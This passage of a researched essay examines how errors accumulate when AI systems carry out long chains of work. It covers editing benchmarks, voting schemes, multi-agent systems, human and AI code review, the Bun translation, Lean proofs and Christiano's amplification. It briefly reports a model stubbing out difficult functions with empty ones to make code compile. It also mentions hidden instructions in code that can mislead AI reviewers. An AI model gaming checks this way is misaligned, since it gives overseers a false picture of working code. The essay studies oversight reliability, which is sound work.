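| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | below 0.1% |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two steps but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can be a poor predictor of how a model performs over a long chain.

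All six models lost less content than a constant rate of decay would predict. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3 percent of the content in its first round trip, 96.8 percent of what remained in its fifth and 99.2 percent in its tenth. This is partly because each set of documents came with only five to ten different edits, so later round trips often repeated earlier ones. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 kept 87 percent of the content when it repeated a single edit ten times, compared with 67 percent when the edits varied.

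But GPT-5.4's losses were already shrinking before any edit could repeat, probably because some documents are much harder to preserve than others. The hard ones lose much of their content early, while the easy ones hardly change, much as a mixture of easy and hard bugs produces a fast start and a long tail. The losses continued when Laban and colleagues extended the chains to 100 steps, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 percent.

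### A few large failures

Most of the loss in individual chains came from large drops rather than many small slips, even though the average score fell smoothly. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least ten points, and these failures caused about 80 percent of the total loss. The share was 81 percent for GPT-5.4 and 86 percent for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The better models had fewer critical failures, and those failures came later.

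Within 20 steps, 55 percent of GPT-5.4's chains had at least one critical failure, compared with 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published averages imply that critical failures lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 48 points in each chain that had any. Its final score of 71.5 percent therefore averages many documents in fairly good condition with many that had lost about half their content.

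These failures also suggest that the risk differs between documents. In the first round trip, 13.9 percent of GPT-5.4's chains had a critical failure. If every document had faced that risk in every round trip, 53 percent would have had one after five, but only 42.5 percent did.

The design gives later steps almost no chance to repair an error. A model that receives a recipe with 800 grams of butter can't determine that the original had 200, and it has no list from which to restore a missing entry. In the simple model of survival, d is close to zero, so DELEGATE-52 mostly measures how often errors enter. There are slight signs of recovery. The falls in GPT-5.4's score added up to an average of 32.7 points per chain, but the final score was only 28.5 points down, so about four points must have been regained. Perhaps a later step sometimes repaired a formatting fault that had hidden correct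 content from the scoring program.

Weaker models mostly deleted content. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for the two Claude models, where most of the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A wrong amount in a complete set of accounts is a silent error, harder to notice than a missing page. A program could catch deletions by counting the entries before and after each edit, and many wrong amounts by comparing the totals. DELEGATE-52 had no such checks between steps.

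### Differences between documents and working conditions

Python programs were the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models returned them almost intact, scoring at least 98 percent after 20 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields, more than any other model. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured documents than with ordinary prose. The Python result shows that models can rearrange a program and restore it, which is easier than writing a new one without bugs.

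Laban and colleagues also varied the conditions for GPT-5.4. In the main test, the model received the files it had to edit and others on a similar topic that were unrelated to the task. The tests of document size left out those extra files and used five fields.

| Condition | After 2 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Without the unrelated files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
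| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Size test, 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Size test, 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Removing the unrelated files made almost no difference at first but had raised scores six points by the end. The effect of document size also grew, from seven points after two steps to more than 30 points after 20 steps. A test of a model on a single short edit would miss most of both effects.

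All four models in this test did worse when they had tools to read and write files and run code. This is surprising, because a tool can change one line and leave the others alone, while a model without tools has to write out the entire document again. Even with tools, the models wrote out many files themselves instead of editing them with code, and GPT-5.4 used code for only 45 percent of its edits. The models also had to process two to five times as much text with tools as without them. Laban and colleagues built only a basic set of tools, so this is weak evidence about the more developed systems that programmers use.

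### Limits of the simulation

DELEGATE-52 covers only reversible edits, and few people would ask for ten edits and their reversals. No user looked at the documents between steps. A real user might have noticed a large failure and started again from a saved copy, which would have prevented much of the loss. Each score also covers two steps, so readers can't tell whether the edit or its reversal caused the damage.

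The scores may also be biased in the models' favour, because a model that ignored an instruction and returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, found that models had attempted the edit in 94 percent of a sample of about 12,400 steps. In about one step in six, however, they had carried out only part of it, which probably made the edit easier to reverse.

The paper led to a public discussion about whether AI systems are reliable enough for delegated work. Microsoft Research's reply, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), describes the research team's aim as developing better ways to evaluate long tasks. The scores may soon be out of date. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are 16 months apart, and the score after 20 steps rose from 14.7 percent for the first to 71.5 percent for the second.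 GPT-5.4 is from March 2026, and later models may do considerably better.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Every step in DELEGATE-52 began in a new session. A model that performs many steps in one session has its earlier answers in view, including the wrong ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a simple task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every step the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

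The models answered without first reasoning in writing. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 steps more than half the time. The error rate per step rose as the session went on, though a constant rate of about 4.5 percent would have been enough to produce that result.

One possible cause was the growing amount of text. To separate this from the effect of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. They measured accuracy at step 100, counting a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and this was true of larger models too.

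Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer may be likely. Something similar happened with the blurred passage, where each worker's wrong words influenced the next worker, but here the mistakes did not need to fit together or look plausible.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering. Their accuracy at step 100 stayed stable even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also didn't see their earlier reasoning or refer back to their earlier answers. Self-conditioning may matter less for newer models that reason this way, although the controlled test covered only one model family.

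The evidence from more realistic tasks is less conclusive. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs in three other benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but a system can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as never having understood the task.

The researchers also tried several remedies on models without this kind of reasoning. Showing a model only its most recent steps helped, much as a newcomer may do better without the previous person's assumptions. This worked because the latest total contained everything the model needed, which is rarely true of a large program. When asked to check their previous total before each step, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up the space available for text and accuracy then fell sharply. Reasoning models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes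 made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

### Voting on a million steps

Voting worked much better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models that tried to write out long solutions went wrong within a few hundred moves.

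Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received a general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions, which were passed to the next call. The chain was about 25,000 times as long as the longest relay, and each call had very little text to process.

The system asked for several answers at every step and accepted one only when it was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

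1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For example, suppose that a model is right 99 percent of the time and makes its errors independently:

| Required lead, k | Average number of wrong moves accepted | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about a hundred times rarer, so the number of votes needed grows very slowly with the length of the chain. Because GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than the model in this example, a lead of three votes was enough, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

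The method needs small steps because the votes must match exactly. If each move is right with probability p, a vote covering m moves is entirely right with probability pᵐ. At 99 percent accuracy per move and with the same required lead, voting on blocks of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves. Blocks of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much, because the system would hardly ever receive two identical answers.

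Voting also requires an easy way to tell whether two answers agree. Two calls that choose the same move give the same short answer, but two programmers can write different code that does the same thing. That would have made most steps in the relay's puzzle hard to vote on.

Voting fails if the model prefers a wrong answer at some step, because more votes then make that answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues therefore looked for shared errors. In two runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, some steps were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format. When answers grew longer than about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from roughly one in 1,000 to about one in ten. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number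 of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

This may explain why voting helped so little in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Their voters all saw the same record of earlier steps, so the same mistakes could mislead them all, whereas each voter on the puzzle saw only one position.

The result supports Rohin Shah's argument that copies of an AI system can follow a careful protocol that would be hard to teach to a group of strangers. It is also some of the best evidence for factored cognition, but the task was unusually favourable. People already knew how to divide the puzzle into identical moves, and a short ordinary program can solve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and wanted only to test whether models can carry out a known plan. They put the strategy in the prompt for every call. If that strategy had contained an error, the voters could all have followed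 it for a million steps without disagreeing.

### How errors spread among several agents

Many AI systems divide work among *agents*, which are language models that take a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, and respond to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, in 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements. It kept the tools, instructions and amount of computing the same.

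When the agents worked without contact and the system combined their results at the end, errors multiplied by 17.2 compared with a single agent. When a central agent coordinated the work and checked results before combining them, the factor was 4.4. These factors refer to mistakes in the agents' step-by-step records, not to failed tasks. Failures could become 17 times as common only if a single agent failed less than 6 percent of the time, and single agents failed far more often than that on at least some of the tasks.

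Agents working separately did worst, even though independence makes a second check more valuable. A second check helps only if somebody compares the results. When separate agents each supply a different part of the answer, every part is another place for a mistake.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) treats the central agent as a checker with a fixed probability of detecting each error. On that assumption, a fall from 17.2 to 4.4 means that the central agent caught about 74 percent of the errors, well above the roughly half that human reviewers found in a small piece of code with planted bugs. Nobody measured this rate directly. The central agent may also prevent errors by giving clearer instructions, and the calculation assumes that the agents err independently.

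Fewer errors did not always mean better results. Central coordination improved performance by 81 percent on a financial task that was easy to divide. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous ones, every arrangement with several agents did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to communication between agents, which left less computing for the task itself. Steps in a chain usually depend on earlier ones, so adding agents may do more harm than good unless their job is to check.

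*From Spark to Fire* (2026) followed a single planted error through groups of agents. In systems that passed work along a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. In more connected groups, an agent could receive the error from several others, and each exposure made it more likely to adopt the error. A chain may be safer in one respect, because a single agent can stop the error by rejecting it. But the experimenters put the error in the first agent's basic instructions, which gave that agent a strong reason to accept it. An ordinary mistake might not spread as easily.

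### Finding the step that went wrong

When a group of agents fails, its log usually records what each agent did, so another model could in principle read the log and find the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people had marked the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred.

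The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were also too inaccurate to be useful in practice. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. Looking for a single responsible step may also be part of the difficulty, since a failure can require mistakes at two different steps, as the old flaw in OpenBSD did.

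At that accuracy, someone who repaired the step picked out by the method would be repairing the right one about one time in seven. Bisection would be more reliable if the system saved its work after every step and there were a suitable test, because the searcher would not have to judge from the log which step went wrong.

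## People checking work produced by AI

A person who checks an AI system's work joins the chain at the end, having built none of it. Like any newcomer to the chain, they have to understand the work before they can look for mistakes, but they may have far more to read. In one case from 2026, AI agents produced a million-line code change in 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 2,000 hours to read it, or about a year of full-time work.

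### More code and fewer human readers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed code changes per engineer within a year. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90 percent of its changes to AI.

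AI use may not explain the whole rise. He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate was that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company also set no limit on spending on AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable place for such a gain.

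Reviewers could not keep up because the number of proposed changes across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of changes that received | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes also grew, about nine times as many as before received no human review. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each reviewer would have had to read roughly 3.5 times as many lines to cover everything.

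The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Like an unchanged line in a chain, an approval without comment is ambiguous. However, people did not simply approve AI-written changes unchecked. These changes drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

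### What flat revert rates can show

A *revert* undoes a change that has already become part of the program. The share of reverts at the company fell slightly during the study. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow up with a bug repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take both findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because reverts would probably have jumped if AI-written code had regularly broken things people use every day.

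But a revert happens only if somebody notices the error, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of repairing it. If 40 of every 1,000 changes contain an error, and people notice half of those errors and revert half of what they notice, there are ten reverts. If errors double to 80 but people notice only a quarter of them, there are still ten reverts, while unnoticed errors rise from 20 to 60.

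The study also ended too soon to catch errors that take a long time to find. AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of this code was only a few months old in April 2026. In the count of Linux bugs, 43 percent of those eventually fixed had lasted more than a year. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, tripling the number of changes would roughly triple the number of errors.

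The share of changes that developers accepted is even less informative. He et al. call it essentially flat, but it fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the share not accepted rose from 9 to 15 percent. The acceptance rate also depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the reviewers had changed more than any other part of the process.

### People reviewing with help from AI

An AI reviewer can look at every change, but people still have to decide what to do with its findings. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention, and the developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident.

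AI suggestions can add to reviewers' work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested code. Reviewers who saw the suggestions spent 5.5 percent longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. The slowdown disappeared when the tool collapsed the suggestion for reviewers and showed it in full only to the person who had written the change.

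Reviewers may check less because an AI system has already reviewed the work. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would assume the bot had reported everything worth reporting. That is only one person's worry, but the students who inspected circuit boards after a seemingly reliable robot missed more defects than those working alone.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how much such trust can matter, although its reviewers appear to have been prompted language models rather than people. The reviewers checked drafts from a writer with a 30 percent error rate. All 40 who knew the true rate looked up at least one figure, and no wrong figure reached the client. Of the 40 who believed the rate was 3 percent, 29 looked up nothing, and 22.5 percent of the group's briefs went out with a wrong figure. Every reviewer in the experiment who looked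 up a line that exposed the error corrected it, so errors got through only when reviewers did not look up such a line.

A warning may not be enough to prevent this. *Counting the Bandages* cites work on AI code reviewers in which what helped was removing misleading information about a change, rather than warning the reviewers about it. Hiding an earlier checker's results from the next one follows the same reasoning.

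### What AI reviewers catch

In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in AI-written code. Newer models can also run the code and write their own tests, but they still miss many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 AI-written repairs to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models had no access to the internet or to the official repairs.

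Each model reviewed every repair at several settings of "effort", which controls how much work it does before answering.

| Model | Wrong repairs accepted, low effort | Wrong repairs accepted, high effort | Correct repairs rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 (65%) | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 (78%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 |

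At low effort, Opus reviewed 18 of the 90 repairs without writing any reasoning and accepted all 18, six of which were wrong. At high effort, a review cost about 12 cents. If one in six incoming repairs were wrong, these high-effort reviews would raise the share of accepted repairs that are correct from 83 to 91 percent. That is a real improvement for the price, but a project that relied on these reviews alone would still accept many wrong repairs.

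Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes software for running such reviewers, so they had no obvious reason to make the models look bad. The stricter standard is open to dispute because it uses tests based on the official repair, and some of those tests check for behaviour the original bug report may not have asked for. An AI system that assessed the 55 wrong repairs judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases and did not require it in 32. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable decisions. Without those 32 repairs, the sample was too small to confirm that more effort helps.

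People found about half of the planted bugs in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. These models did about as well, but the two results are not really comparable because the ordinary tests had already removed the more obvious errors from the repairs to Django.

AI reviewers also report problems that aren't real. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at fixing them, and worst at telling which of its findings are real. The Claude models rejected few correct repairs, but they had to give a single verdict and could reject a repair only for a defect that mattered. If a reviewer instead reports everything that looks doubtful, someone has to sort the findings, which takes up the human attention the reviewer was supposed to save.

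### Mistakes that models share

Running an inexpensive AI reviewer several times adds little if it repeats its mistakes. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the repairs again at high effort, and no verdict changed. Eleven of those repairs were wrong. If Opus had an independent 45 percent chance of accepting a wrong repair each time, the chance of it giving the same verdicts on all 11 again would be less than one in a thousand. Its misses therefore seem to depend on the particular repair rather than on chance.

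Using a different model may not help either. After the main test, all three models reviewed three further repairs at low, medium and high effort. Two of the repairs were wrong, and all nine combinations of model and effort accepted both. If their misses were independent, all nine would accept a given wrong repair less than 1 percent of the time. Two repairs are a very small sample, though, and both were of an unusual type. The models also come from one company and may have been trained on much the same material.

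*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used four models from three families. Some of its planted bugs were errors only by the conventions of a trade, such as an insurance calculation that treats every year as having 365 days. The models caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Each experiment used only five short functions, so the percentages mean little, but the results suggest that a second model family is useful when it happens to recognize a convention that the first does not. If the convention exists only inside one company, every model may miss the bug unless somebody writes the rule down.

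There is less evidence from everyday work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected many AI reviews of AI-written changes, but could not test for shared mistakes because it had no record of the real defects or of which models had done the work. Ron and colleagues compared AI-written missile programs and found that they often failed on the same inputs, even when they came from different tools.

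*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human inspection. It acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of weaknesses it tends to write, so it recommends using several reviewers based on different models. All of them must approve a change before it goes in, so any one that sees a problem can block it. Attackers could still mislead AI reviewers by hiding instructions in the code, a danger the paper says nobody has fully solved.

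People and models notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 447 comments by human reviewers with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT made the same point as the human reviewer in only 10 percent of cases, and it raised many issues that the people had not mentioned. This is a reason to expect a person and a model together to find more problems than two runs of one model. The comments concerned code quality in general, so the comparison does not show how many serious bugs each would miss.

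### A million lines checked by tests

When nobody can read all of the work, people can test what it does. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used a pre-release Anthropic model to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of the model worked at the same time and produced the million-line change mentioned above. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product.

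A translation is easier to check than new code because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual comparisons. Sumner accepted the translation only once every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. It also helped that the tests already existed, because according to *Vibe Coding*, tests written by AI systems are worse at exposing faults than tests written by people, even when they run and pass.

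Two more copies of the model reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the first copy's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Sumner compared a lot of the code with the original himself, but part of his review was checking whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences. He also changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one stage, when the goal was to make the program compile, the model replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

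By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 errors that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the program always carries out an instruction written inside an assertion. The Rust command that replaced it is left out of the version built for users, along with any instruction inside it. One such instruction updated a list of files, so the program worked correctly in the debugging version but failed to update the list in the version for users.

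Another error began as a temporary value. The model wrote 64 where the original program used 2,048, and left a comment that a later phase should supply the proper number, but nobody replaced the 64. As a result, Bun could track only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million, which was too few for some real projects. The comment recorded the kind of doubt that usually gets lost in a handoff, yet the error survived the reviews and the full test suite.

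The lower limit also exposed a much older mistake. The Zig program had an off-by-one error at the end of a list, and the Rust translation copied it. The tests checked the new program against what people already expected of the old one, so they could not reveal a fault in the original that no test had triggered. When real projects triggered the error, Rust stopped the program, whereas the old version on macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the list without warning.

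Nineteen errors are few for a million lines, but that was the count after only eight weeks. Wide use is some evidence that nothing obvious is broken. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the translated Bun since June 17. Willison (2026), a programmer, found in his own copy of Claude Code a Bun version number newer than any official release. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. But a lack of complaints, like a flat revert rate, is better evidence about errors that interrupt people than about silent ones.

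### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas even a million comparisons cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the proof is written in the formal language of a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the software can check every step. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions by a then unreleased model, along with Lean proofs. The model produced the arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

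The manuscript was 249 pages long. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that lets an author leave a step unproved. A file could still rest on extra assumptions, which Lean calls axioms, but Lean can list them. Once the check succeeds, a reader no longer has to read the argument line by line to know that the conclusion follows.

The reader still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every pandigital step number with at most ten digits begins with 9, which is true because 9876543210 is the only one. If they write "fewer than ten digits" by mistake, Lean will still accept a proof, because no such numbers exist. For the same reason, it would accept a proof that they all begin with 4.

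Slips like this can also go unnoticed in the definitions a statement depends on. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the whole proof, but it takes someone who knows the field. Asking a second AI system to write the formal statement would not remove the problem, because that system might misread the original sentence in the same way.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. Some of the results have formal proofs checked in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. One expert spending a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all. Without a formal proof, nothing can quickly replace that work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which released an earlier model's attempts at ten research problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

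Willison (2026) pointed out in August that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Knowing how often the model's arguments fail would give readers some idea of how sceptical to be of a result without a Lean proof, though it makes no difference to a valid Lean proof.

### An overseer made from short contributions

Researchers who studied factored cognition were also interested in the problem that people may have to judge work no single person can evaluate. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is an attempt to build a stronger judge from many small pieces of thinking.

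An *overseer* gives or approves the answers an AI system learns from. In the first round, the overseer is a person working alone. In the next, it is a team, in which the person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives them to copies of the system trained so far, and combines their answers. The team can answer harder questions than the person can, but it is slow, so the developers train a new system to give the team's answers directly. Copies of the new system then help the person in the next round. After several rounds, the overseer may be able to judge work that is too hard for any member of the team to judge alone, even if each contribution is short.

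Such an overseer can also pass on mistakes. Suppose the person consults ten copies of an AI system, each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of going badly wrong, and one bad reply spoils the result. The team then fails about 1 percent of the time. If each new system fails as often as the team that trained it, the next team will fail 9.5 percent of the time and the one after that 63 percent. An error in an early round would reach the final system through its training, and the developers could not remove it by correcting one line.

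### Voting among copies

Christiano proposed *reliability amplification* in 2016 to counter this loss. Three copies of the system discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties settled at random.

If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being bad, two or more of the three will be bad only about 0.03 percent of the time. The more common problem, at about 2.9 percent, is one bad copy among two sound ones. What happens then depends on how well the sound copies recognise a good proposal:

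| How often the bad copy's proposal wins against two sound ones | Overall chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One time in three, as in a random choice | 1% |
| One time in ten | 0.32% |
| Never | 0.03% |

In the best case, the gain from using groups of three can outweigh the damage from combining many replies. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being bad, a team that consults ten such groups would fail about 0.3 percent of the time, so errors would become rarer with each round. If the chance is 5 percent, the team would fail about 7 percent of the time, and errors would become more common. The copies must therefore be fairly reliable to begin with. They also spend part of their time discussing one another's proposals, which leaves less time for the question.

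The calculation treats each copy's failure as independent and equally likely on every question. But voting makes errors more likely on questions that the copies usually get wrong. If each of the three copies has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, at least two will be wrong about 65 percent of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

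This is a serious gap, because current models' mistakes often do depend on the question. Voting worked on the million-step puzzle, where the model hardly ever failed twice at the same step. But Opus reviewed 20 repairs a second time and gave the same verdict on every one, so a vote among three copies would probably have accepted nearly all the wrong repairs one copy accepted.

The copies must also be able to agree. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies cannot distinguish the good answers from the bad one, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1 percent. They need to be about equally capable too, since a bad copy much cleverer than the others might persuade them to accept its proposal.

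Handoffs become a problem again in longer tasks. The copies may choose a proposal because of the plan behind it, but if only the copy that made the plan understands it, the other two cannot take over when that copy later fails. Christiano proposes that the copies develop a shared version of the plan that any of them could continue, as the relay players tried to do with their notes.

A more recent proposal, from the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combines several models and lets the combination decline to answer. If more than half of the models are sound, the proposal's safety guarantees depend only on how much those sound models' answers overlap. The speaker could not say how developers would obtain sound models.
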